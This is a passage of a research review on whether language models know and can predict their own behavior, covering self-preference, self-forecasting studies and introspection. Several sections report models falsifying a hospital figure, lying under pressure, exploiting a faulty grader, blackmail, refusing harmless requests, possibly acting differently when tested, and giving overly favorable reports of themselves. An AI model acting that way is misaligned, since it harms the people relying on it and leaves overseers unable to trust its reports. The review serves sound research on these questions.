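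*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) puts more emphasis on pretraining. *Persona vectors* are directions in a model's internal activity that researchers can amplify to make the model express a trait. Vectors extracted early in pretraining still changed the finished model's behavior, which suggests that post-training adjusts traits that already exist. Šekrst's results suggest that the habit of speaking as an AI comes from fine-tuning. Both can be true if pretraining supplies the traits and post-training determines which of them the assistant attributes to itself.

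Post-training can also lead a model to do something other than what it judges to be right. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave models 248 scenarios in two forms. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital that will receive a bonus that funds her job if it reports emergency waits below thirty minutes. The true average is thirty-eight. One form asks what Dana should do, and the other tells the model that it is Dana and asks it to choose. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when told it was Dana, it falsified the figure in 20 of 32 attempts.

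In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's checks, this model took an action it had judged wrong. It did so less often when the researcher removed the pressure. Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 also showed this gap between judgment and action. Tulu 3, which a different developer built from the same pretrained Llama model, showed no detectable gap, so the difference must come from post-training. The models reasoned before judging but not before acting. When the researcher let them reason before acting too, their choices moved closer to their judgments.

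So if a model predicted its own behavior from its judgment of what is right, its prediction would be too favorable after Meta's training and more accurate after Tulu's. It could learn to make the same prediction in both cases from text about right and wrong.

### Favoring whoever "I" is

If self-enhancement in a model comes from a learned link between "I" and "good", the model should favor whatever identity it takes as its own, even when that identity is false. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested this in 72 experiments with eight models. In the basic task, a model read a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and wrote one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each word.

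GPT-4o strongly favored its own name on its public website. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the model through its programming interface, where it received no hidden instruction stating its identity. When asked there which version of Claude it was, GPT-4o answered Claude 2.0. The researchers could therefore assign it an identity with a single line of instructions.

| What GPT-4o had been told | Words matched in favor of GPT over Gemini |
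|---|---|
| Public website, with its usual instructions | 98% |
| Programming interface, no identity | 53% |
| Programming interface, "you are ChatGPT" | 94% |
| Programming interface, "you are Gemini" | 0.2% |

In most comparisons, Gemini 2.0 Flash also favored the identity it had been given. But when it was told it was GPT, it stopped preferring Gemini to GPT without coming to prefer GPT. Models also favored Kingo, an invented model, when told that they were Kingo. They can't have learned anything good about Kingo from text, so the preference must have come from the link between the name and "I".

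The result helps distinguish between the mechanisms because it requires no private access. If a model's preference for itself came from special knowledge of its own merits, one false sentence shouldn't shift that preference to a rival. To produce the result, a model only has to link "I" to a name and treat "I" as good, and it could learn both from text.

Lehr and colleagues also tried to rule out simpler explanations. Telling a model "you are not ChatGPT" did not make it favor GPT, so seeing the name was not enough to produce the preference. Instructions to be neutral barely reduced the preference, which they took as evidence against role-playing. This second argument is weaker, because a model could play a ChatGPT that considers itself neutral and still prefers ChatGPT. If an assistant is a character that post-training selected, there may be no clear difference between playing a role and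 having an identity.

The preference also affected practical judgments. When models rated job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, they gave significantly higher ratings to the option associated with their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

Models don't always favor themselves, however. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured how 20 models judged their own work. Eight favored themselves, nine were biased against themselves, and three showed no clear bias. Liking one's own name and overrating one's own work seem to be separate tendencies, and neither is a prediction of behavior.

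Assigned roles can also change how a model explains failure. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, gave models records of failed tasks with ambiguous causes. Each model read the same record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer. In 23 of 100 failures involving two AI agents, GPT-5.1 blamed circumstances when it was assigned the agent's role but blamed the agent when it was assigned the reviewer's. It did the reverse in 3. The model had the same information both times, so a private signal can't explain the difference.

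GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both viewpoints in 94 of 100 cases when the other party was a human user, compared with 42 when the other party was another AI. Assistant training may discourage models from blaming users and so nearly remove a self-serving pattern that appears elsewhere.

### What is right, what people do and what the model does

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models about someone who witnesses a crime by a person they may know. The scenarios varied in how serious the crime was and whether the culprit was a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative of the witness. The models answered one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?"

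On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time when asked whether something was right and whether they would do it, but only about half the time when asked whether people do it, a self-other gap of roughly 40 points. Their answers about themselves were much closer to their moral judgments than to their predictions about people.

The models also predicted that people would be much less likely to report friends and relatives, while the models' answers about themselves changed little. Students in the jigsaw study similarly expected a group to reduce their peers' helping but not their own. Models could learn this pattern from text without feeling loyalty or misjudging its influence, because writers describe divided loyalties when they write about people but usually recommend reporting when they write about what is right.

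Another possible explanation is the wording. The culprit is the *witness's* friend or relative, not the model's, so when the question changes to "Do you report it?", a model could reasonably answer as an outsider with no reason to protect anyone. It would then be right to ignore the relationship, and the comparison with the students would not be valid. A better question would make the model the witness and the culprit its own friend.

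The researchers also compared four finished versions of OLMo, which differed in size and in whether post-training emphasized reasoning or following instructions. The table lists their shares of yes answers but doesn't label them by version.

| What is right | What people do | What the model does | Self-other gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 75% | 60% | −14 |
| 99% | 78% | 99% | +21 |
| 77% | 13% | 61% | +48 |
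| 84% | 11% | 53% | +42 |

One version predicted more reporting from people than from itself, so the gap can reverse even within one family of models. We can't attribute the differences to post-training alone, because the models also varied in size. The study also didn't measure behavior, so it can't show whether any of the models was too optimistic about itself.

### An experiment still to run

No published study seems to have run Epley and Dunning's full design on language models, which would mean asking a model to predict whether it and others would do the same good deed, then measuring what each does. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared 24 models' claims of altruism with their choices and found the claims higher by about 12 points, but it did not test predictions about peers. *Strangers to Themselves* comes closest because it compares models' predictions about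 themselves with both their measured behavior and their answers about a generic agent. Models understated their harmful behavior more when the question was about themselves. However, the comparison was with AI agents, and the behaviors were mostly failures such as lying or misusing a tool.

A full test would need a new good deed, because the daffodil study is probably in models' training data. It would also need to include the same facts about the model and about someone else, including how firmly each intends to help. If the model's self-prediction were still higher, the researchers could vary the strength of the stated intention and compare how much each forecast changed. A model that only copied favorable claims would raise every self-prediction by about the same amount, whereas one that had learned to overweight intentions would raise them more as the stated intention grew stronger. Either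 pattern could be learned from text alone. To show that a model was using a private signal, the researchers would have to change its actual disposition without changing the prompt, and check whether its forecast changed to match.

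## How well language models predict their own behavior

A language model can predict its own behavior fairly well without any information specific to itself. If AI assistants behave alike, a general description of assistants will be roughly right about each one. To test whether a model has self-knowledge, researchers have to compare its forecasts with forecasts that use no information about that model.

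In *Strangers to Themselves*, Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar made this comparison with nine *evaluations*, sets of tests that measure how often a model does something. One measured sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user who wrongly disagrees. The others measured factual accuracy, demographic bias, lying under pressure, misuse of tools, exploiting a faulty marking scheme, breaking an airline's rules, transferring customers to a human agent, and extreme acts such as blackmail.

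The tests, run between June and August 2026, covered six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last three were each tested twice, once with step-by-step reasoning switched off and once with a little of it, for a total of twelve entries.

### One model under pushback

In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 academic subjects. Whenever it answers correctly, the user insists that another option is right. The model's rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers it then abandons. Each subject is one *condition*, and forecasts score well if they are higher for subjects where the model gives in more often. The score measures discrimination between situations that one model faces, not between people.

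Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B in how many of 100 such situations it would change its answer. It predicted 0 for every subject. Because identical forecasts can't rank the subjects, the researchers gave them a score of zero. For the one subject they use as an example, Llama also predicted that a capable AI assistant would give in 0% of the time.

They then showed Llama the exact questions and the user's objections, asked it to forecast its response to each, and averaged its forecasts for each subject. These averages correlated with its behavior at .20. The rates at which other models gave in, which can be measured without asking Llama anything, correlated with Llama's at .37.

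The final test used 23 subjects, so the 95% confidence interval for the .20 runs from about −.23 to .57. One model's result on one evaluation is therefore weak evidence, and the main results are averages over up to 93 combinations of model and evaluation.

### How much there is to know

Even a model with exact estimates of its own tendencies could not predict its measured rates perfectly, because sampling adds noise. If it gives in 30% of the time in some subject, its rate in a sample of 20 answers will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. The *noise ceiling* is the correlation a perfect forecaster would reach despite this noise. It equals the square root of the reliability of the measured rates, so a reliability of 0.81 gives a ceiling of 0.9. Blandfort and Pawar left out cases with a reliability below 0.5 and cases in which a model behaved the same way in every condition.

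Self-knowledge also can't show up in a behavior on which all models are alike. The researchers estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behavior is its own:

self-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling. For sycophancy, *r* averaged 0.67, so the share would be about 45% if the ceiling were 0.9.

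The estimates ranged from about 4% for factual accuracy, because the same subjects are hard for different models, to about 97% for breaking airline rules. So a model that predicts its own accuracy no better than general knowledge about models would has missed very little. The same result for airline rules would be more informative, but that evaluation had only seven test conditions, too few for a precise correlation.

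### Asking about "you" and about AI agents in general

The table shows the average correlations between forecasts and a model's measured behavior. In the last column, the forecast is the average of the other models' self-reports.

| What the forecaster sees | The model, about itself | The model, about capable AI agents in general | Other models, about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
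| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Models predicted their own behavior better when they saw the items, but asking about "you" rather than a generic agent did not help. With the items in view, the generic-agent question did 0.03 better than the question about the model itself (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.10). The best predictor was the average measured behavior of the other models, at +0.53.

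Much of other models' apparent advantage over self-prediction in the +0.35 result could come from averaging, because the errors of individual forecasters partly cancel out. If ten models' answers each correlate at .25 with a model's behavior and at .50 with one another, their average will correlate with that behavior at about .34. Comparing single forecasters is fairer. A model's answers correlated at .27 with its own behavior and at .25 with another model's, a difference of only .02.

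A model's own record didn't give it an advantage either. Models that saw their own measured rates in other conditions scored +0.19 on their forecasts, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, scored +0.28. Sonnet 4 may be a better analyst than some of the models it read about, so six models also read one another's records. They forecast about as well from their own record (0.24) as from another model's (0.25).

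After the researchers accounted for other models' behavior, forecasts based on the exact items still had a correlation of .12 with the model's own behavior. This weak correlation could reflect self-knowledge, or just a good reading of the items that the other models don't share.

In a related test, models saw exam questions and forecast how a named model would do on them. Their forecasts fit their own results (.28) better than the named model's (.21). Working through a question seems to give a model some information about how it will answer, which then affects its forecast, whichever model it is forecasting. People similarly use themselves as evidence about others.

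The generic question may still have led models to think about themselves. The description before it said "you", so a model could have imagined its own response and reported that. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person. With the items shown, forecasts about "you" and about AI assistants scored .37 and .38. With only a description, they scored .07 and .06. The generic question's earlier advantage therefore depends on the wording, but asking a model about itself is still no better than asking about AI assistants.

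Models gave different forecasts for themselves than for AI agents in general. If this difference reflected self-knowledge, a model should have forecast more for itself than for AI agents in general wherever it does more than other models. In four versions of this test, the correlation between the forecast and actual differences was between −.03 and +.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

### The favorable shift

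Asking about "you" changes how high the forecasts are. The table gives the average forecast minus the measured rate, in percentage points, when models saw only a description. The last column is the difference between the two forecasts, apart from rounding.

| Behavior | Error, asked about itself | Error, asked about AI agents | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to pushback | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Exploiting a faulty marking scheme | −2 | +31 | −32 |
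| Breaking airline rules | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Misusing tools | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Blackmail and other extreme acts | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| Handing a customer to a human | −38 | −11 | −27 |
| Answering factual questions correctly | −8 | −15 | +7 |

Across six harmful behaviors, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general (confidence interval 11 to 19). The gap was 9 points when they saw the exact items. For accuracy, where a high rate is flattering, models predicted higher rates for themselves than for other agents. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, although they had predicted in advance that self-forecasts would be too low overall.

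Models' favorable forecasts of their own behavior are sometimes more accurate than their forecasts for AI agents in general. For example, models were almost right about how often they exploit the marking scheme but greatly overestimated how often AI agents in general do. Across all the evaluations, the self-forecasts were 19 points too low on average and the generic forecasts were 7 points too low. But the average size of the error, ignoring its direction, was 25 points for the self-forecasts and 27 for the generic ones.

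The shift might also come from how models interpret the question. A model may treat "Would you do this?" as a question about its policy, and answer 0% if the policy is not to do it. In one comparison that changed only the subject of the question, 72% of answers about "you" were exactly 0%, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents. Rounding down to 0% would lower the forecasts for any uncommon act, good or bad, much as the yes/no question may have inflated the daffodil forecasts. It could explain why models so rarely predict that they will transfer a customer to a human, even though there is nothing wrong with doing so.

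But rounding is only part of the explanation. When the researchers described the marking-scheme test more fully, to make clear that the act meant choosing a wrong answer for points, one Gemini model's average forecast fell from 75% to 0%. The fuller description kept the form of the question and changed only how bad the act sounded.

Models might predict their own behavior accurately but misreport it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar asked some models only how many behaviors on a list they would engage in, which lets a model report a bad one without naming it. The resulting forecasts had a correlation of .00 with actual behavior.

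### Larger models and further training

The frontier models' forecasts about themselves were about as accurate as the smaller models' (difference +0.02, confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), though the interval leaves room for a modest improvement. When shown the exact items, frontier models scored .36 and smaller ones .32 on the four evaluations that suited both groups. But the frontier models did as well when asked about AI agents in general, and their forecasts fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own, so they seem better at predicting how assistants generally behave.

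Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn this theory from text about AI assistants, and that neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. If so, there is no obvious reason for scale alone to improve self-prediction.

Good behavior also makes the frontier models harder to test. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in the blackmail scenarios and others like them, so a forecast of 0% would have been exactly right. But a correlation can't be calculated when the outcome never varies, and the researchers had to drop these cases.

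They also tried to train four models to know themselves better, using records of how strongly each model's answers to yes/no questions leaned toward "yes". The training improved the models' predictions of that tendency. On new kinds of question, the correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predicted and actual leaning rose from .46 to .93.

However, the training changed the behavior that the models were learning to predict. Afterward, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts matched the behavior in its training records (.95) better than its current behavior (.85), while Llama's matched its current behavior better.

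More seriously, the gains hardly carried over to the nine evaluations. The clearest exception was demographic bias, where the correlation between Gemma-4-31B's self-forecasts and its behavior rose by .41. But the correlation between other models' average behavior and Gemma's also rose, by .12, because training had made Gemma more typical. That leaves a rise of about .29 that could reflect self-knowledge. The equivalent figures for the other three models were between .07 and .14.

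Blandfort and Pawar tentatively suggest that while a model produces a single answer, nothing in it represents how often it behaves a certain way across many situations, so training can only teach it which number goes with which kind of question.

The researchers list several limits on their conclusions. The evaluations are public, which should make forecasting easier, but models may behave differently when they recognize a test. In evaluations with long tasks, models saw only the opening, so a poor forecast may reflect how hard it is to predict the course of a long exchange. A single percentage may not capture all the information a model has, and the researchers can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting. Three of the researchers' thirteen advance predictions were wrong, including one about which evaluations would show the most self-knowledge.

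### People and models compared

Models and people both shift their forecasts in their own favor. The students in the daffodil class predicted they would be 27 points more likely than their classmates to do a good deed, and models predicted they would be 15 points less likely than AI agents in general to do bad ones. People's forecasts about others were usually much more accurate than their forecasts about themselves, while models' two forecasts were about equally far off.

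People and models differ more in what they know about themselves. In one of the voting studies, people's forecasts of their own voting correlated at .51 with what they did. But that correlation is across people, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's is across situations for one model. A forecaster who knew nothing about individuals could still work out that pushback succeeds more often in some subject areas than in others, but couldn't predict differences between voters. The .51 must therefore reflect information about the person. The equivalent test for models is whether those that claim more of a tendency also show more of it.

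For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and found that the models' answers formed five stable traits. He then asked 151 people to rate the models' replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation between the models' answers and people's ratings was .09, with a confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Even with the noise in the ratings, correlations of .55 to .78 would have been possible.

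Models' claims about their verbosity came closest to people's ratings (.40), but even that figure was uncertain. Their claims about caution matched the ratings poorly (−.14), although raters saw clear differences between models. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded than average.

Contreras also had AI models rate the replies. For responsiveness, models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the AI ratings but only at .18 with the human ratings. A researcher who used only the AI ratings could have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness accurately.

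The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because all these tests concern behavior that an outsider can observe. In Vazire's research, people were clearly better than their friends at judging their own internal traits, but the two did about equally well on neutral, observable behavior. Those friends had spent years watching the person, though, while the other models in Blandfort and Pawar's study had seen nothing of the model whose behavior their answers predicted.

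### Do models overstate their altruism?

Sandro Andric's *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* seems to give a simple measure of the favorable error. He had 24 models rate their agreement with 15 statements about their own altruism, on a scale from 1 to 7, and choose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 scenarios. Their average rating was 5.65, which is 77.5% of the way from 1 to 7, but they chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. The difference is 11.9 points (confidence interval 7.1 to 16.7), and 18 of the 24 models rated themselves more than 5 points above their choices.

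Andric converted each rating to a percentage by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6, so 1 becomes 0%, 4 becomes 50% and 7 becomes 100%. But a rating measures how strongly a model agrees with a statement, not how often it expects to act that way. For example, a model that gives a 6 to the statement that it usually encourages small favors has not predicted that it will do so 83% of the time.

The choice rate has no natural zero point either, because it depends on how much the scenarios demand. In one, the model chooses between keeping all of $100 and donating all of it, and in another between swimming out to a drowning stranger and waiting for help. Less demanding scenarios would have raised the 65.6% without affecting the ratings. In a pilot study that added a balanced option, every model chose it every time. The models would have scored 0% for altruism in the pilot if only fully altruistic choices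 had counted, as in the main study.

A tendency to agree with statements could also produce most of the gap. Agreeing lowers the altruism score on only three of the 15 statements, the ones that describe selfishness. If a model rated every statement one point too high, twelve answers would raise its score and three would lower it. Its average would rise by 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, or 10 percentage points, which is nearly the whole gap.

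Andric acknowledges another mismatch. In the scenarios, models advise a friend, so their answers show what they recommend rather than what they would do themselves. This matters less because many of the statements are also about advising users.

The models' ranking is more informative than the gap between their ratings and choices, because the ranking doesn't depend on the conversion. Grok 4 Fast rated itself as more altruistic than GPT-4o did (89% versus 73%) but chose altruistically less often (56% versus 71%). Across all 24 models, ratings and choices correlated at .36, with a confidence interval from −.04 to .66. Models that rate themselves as more altruistic may therefore behave somewhat more altruistically, but 24 models are too few to be sure.

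A better test would ask each model to predict the percentage of these same scenarios in which it will choose the altruistic option. Blandfort and Pawar do measure forecasts and behavior on the same scale, so their results are better evidence that models describe themselves too favorably.

### When stated preferences predict behavior

Other researchers have found that models' stated preferences predict their behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), five frontier models compared 72 possible recipients of a donation. In separate conversations, a user who had won a lottery asked the models which of two recipients to give the money to. The rankings from these comparisons correlated with the models' advice at .94 to .98.

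The wording of the questions makes this result less surprising. To measure preferences, the researchers asked which recipient had the most positive impact on the world. A model that answers that question consistently will give matching advice about a donation without having to forecast its own behavior. The models' refusals are more informative. Models refused more often to choose when a pair included recipients they ranked low, with correlations of .57 to .83. But a model may have ranked some recipients low because they were controversial, and the controversy could also explain the refusals.

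The effect nearly disappeared when the behavior was something other than advice. Slama and colleagues had models answer reading questions for a user who promised to donate the prize money. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, with correlations of .55 and .64. Those correlations measure how consistent the pattern was, but the difference in accuracy was small. One of the two models went from 88.9% correct for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred. Another model showed the opposite tendency. On longer tasks, the researchers found no effect in any model, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

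*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models write better when the prize is an outcome they prefer. Seven models first chose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and a ranking fitted to these choices predicted 94% of their other choices. Each model then wrote essays and other texts in a competition, with either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome as the prize. AI judges who didn't know the prize preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. Texts written after a direct appeal to do good work won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were able to write better and the judges were able to detect the improvement.

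The results are mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a longer task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict their choices in the last round of economic games, when there were no future rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would take for itself.

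Models' statements also predict their behavior better when both occur in the same conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they meant to play a card game, and then tested them in the same conversation. The correlation between stated intentions and behavior averaged .40 across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, close to the .47 typical for people. Answers to broad personality questions predicted almost nothing. When the researchers tested behavior in a separate conversation, the correlation for sycophancy collapsed.

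A model produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, so its stated intention can influence what it does next. Dunning suspected that a generous forecast similarly influences people, who then have to live up to it. But the influence doesn't always help. In a fourth task, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave *more* stereotyped answers (−.59). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even the average over all four tasks was negative (−.53).

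The match between a model's stated values and its choices also depends on which answers it is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values with the choices they made in moral dilemmas. The match was often poor when the questions about values forced models to pick one of two. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about .2 to .7 when it could also say "it depends" or that it had no preference, and only clear preferences were counted. Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas lowered many models' correlations to zero or below, because so few clear choices remained.

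These results don't conflict with Blandfort and Pawar's findings. A model can have a stable preference that affects both its stated views and its advice, and still be unable to predict how often it gives in to pushback. Most of the preference studies also lack a comparison with other models. If the five models in Slama's study favor the same charities, one model's ranking would predict another's advice almost as well as its own, and the correlation of .98 would not be evidence of anything specific to the model that gave the answers.

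## Whether language models have private access to their own states

A person can tell that she is hungry without observing her own behavior, but other people have to infer it from what she says and does. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain *privileged access*, which is access to information about one's own states that an outside observer with the same behavioral evidence lacks.

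If a model predicts its own behavior better than an equally informed outsider does, it may be using something the outsider lacks. The models in Blandfort and Pawar's study had almost no such advantage, but most of them had not been trained to predict themselves.

### Training an insider and an outsider

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behavior and a second model to predict the first's. They asked about a property of an answer rather than the answer itself. For example, a model might complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" and, in a separate conversation, name the second character of its completion. Other questions were whether the next number in a sequence would be even, or whether the model would choose the wealth-seeking option. Models had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

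The method has three steps:

1. The researchers record how a model answers many prompts, and train it to predict properties of those answers.
2. They train a different model on the same number and mix of facts about the first model's answers.
3. They ask both models to predict the first model's answers to new kinds of prompts.

The table shows how often the forecasts were right for one pair of models.

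| Forecaster | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, yet it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Suppose that accuracy is the sum of the forecaster's general skill, the predictability of the target, and a bonus for predicting oneself. Skill and predictability then cancel out when we subtract the two cross-predictions from the two self-predictions:

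bonus = ½ × [(48.5 + 49.4) − (31.8 + 36.6)] ≈ 15 points

More training would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

The self-trained models could also roughly predict how often their answers would have a given property. For example, if a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter of its answer is "a" 70% of the time. Although the training examples gave only the most likely answer to each prompt, Llama's predictions of such percentages were off by an average of 8.7 points after self-training, compared with 21.3 after cross-training.

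Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behavior.

The advantage in self-prediction did not extend to sycophancy. Llama's predictions of whether pressure would change its answer were right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were right 76.5% of the time. Models also failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

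### Simulating the answer

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by starting to do the task. If it were asked for the second letter of its answer, part of the network would work out that it would write "Fuji", and later layers would pick out the "u". People can do something similar. Someone who wonders what she would say if a friend said "salt" may find that "pepper" comes to mind.

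An outsider can't run the same simulation, because it has a different network. Self-simulation therefore gives a model private information, but only about the answer it is about to produce. This limit would explain why models failed on stories and reviews, which are too long to compute in a single step. Self-simulation would also help little in forecasting how often a model gives in to pushback across many conversations, unless the model could simulate a fair sample of them.

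Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation involves privileged access but do not count it as introspection. They also require *second-order computation*, in which the report comes from a state that represents something about another state, such as "I guessed that answer". A model that simulates answering "Fuji" and then reports one of its letters is only doing the original task with one more step.

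This distinction matters more for theories of self-awareness than for forecasts. To overweight an intention as people do, a model would need an internal state that affects its forecast too strongly, but not a second state that represents the first.

### Similarity between models

A model also resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it could predict its own behavior better than another model could, even without introspection. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tried to separate this effect from introspection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models, including versions of OLMo that differed only in the random seed used to start training.

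In their first experiment, models compared pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. The researchers measured each model's preference directly, from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked each model questions such as which sentence was better English. They then correlated the answers of every model A with the direct preferences of every model B, including cases where A and B were the same. In simplified form, their analysis was

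correlation = *a* + *b* × similarity of A and B + *c* × (1 if A is B, otherwise 0)

Privileged access would make *c* positive, but it was not. Similarity raised the correlation (*b* = .10), but after the researchers accounted for it, pairs of models from the same family and pairs of unrelated models both scored about .05 higher than a model paired with itself. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, gave similar results.

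However, a model can answer "Which sentence is better English?" from what it has learned about grammar, without predicting anything about itself, so the experiment tests self-prediction less directly than Binder's does.

The objection from similarity still applies to Binder's results, since Llama and GPT-4o are very different models. Researchers could repeat the test with a model nearly identical to the target as the outside predictor. If the target still predicted itself better, similarity could not explain the advantage. If both predicted the target equally well, the result would be harder to interpret, because a nearly identical model that simulated its own answers would usually get the target's right too.

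Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a self-advantage in models that had no training in self-prediction (*p* = .021), but did not control for similarity. In one of their tasks, a model wrote clues to a secret word and a fresh copy of the same model guessed it. The copy might do well simply because it makes the same word associations as the model that wrote the clues.

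### Cues that anyone can read

A self-report can also depend on evidence available to anyone. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model may correctly report that its temperature is high based on how strange its output is, but any reader of that output could draw the same conclusion.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition of introspection that doesn't require privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that this definition is too lenient. In its experiments, models judged their own sampling temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

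Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in studies that seem to examine a model's internal activity directly. Li Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups by the activity they produced in a model, and showed that the model could learn from examples which group a new sentence belonged to. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only the words going into the model, and it did as well or better. When they redefined the groups so that a sentence's meaning did not indicate its group, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the larger group.

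### Explaining a choice

If a model knows why it made a choice, its explanation should help others predict what it will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how it would judge a patient who differed in one or two respects.

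The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 33%. Actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. About 5% to 15% of explanations were badly misleading, meaning that every forecaster who read them predicted wrongly.

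To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped forecasters more in all five families, by 1.7 (Gemma 3) to 4.3 (GPT-5) points of gain. Forecasters were already right about 70% of the time without an explanation, so the advantage is roughly one extra correct prediction per hundred.

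Similarity could explain such a small advantage. Two models may both say that a patient has heart disease, one because of his age and the other because of his chest pain. If each explains the answer by what it generally treats as important, its explanation will fit its own later choices better than the other model's explanation will. The outside models also had less information than Binder's, because they had not been trained on the target's behavior.

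### Predicting the effect of a change

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave outsiders that training and found no self-advantage. They began with odd behavior in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when the code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

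The researchers then tested whether a model can predict such effects on its own behavior, much like asking the students in the jigsaw study whether having other people present would change how likely they were to help. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on 23,944 examples about itself. They also trained each one, as an outsider, on the other model's examples.

The self-trained model did not predict better than the outsider in either case. About 1,400 new examples for each target should have been enough to detect an advantage of more than three or four points, so one as large as Binder's would have been hard to miss. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either target, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better.

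Belinda Li and colleagues had earlier found a self-advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, predicting whether an answer would change if a hint were missing from the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, a model may have to learn how it behaves in general before training can teach it to use any private information, and this learning takes longer when the situations are varied.

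### Preferences that nobody could guess

According to Singh and colleagues, the most carefully controlled evidence for introspection comes from an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which condo to buy. The researchers randomly set how much each person cared about five features, but showed the models only examples of choices. In separate conversations, the models then generated estimates of how much weight each feature had.

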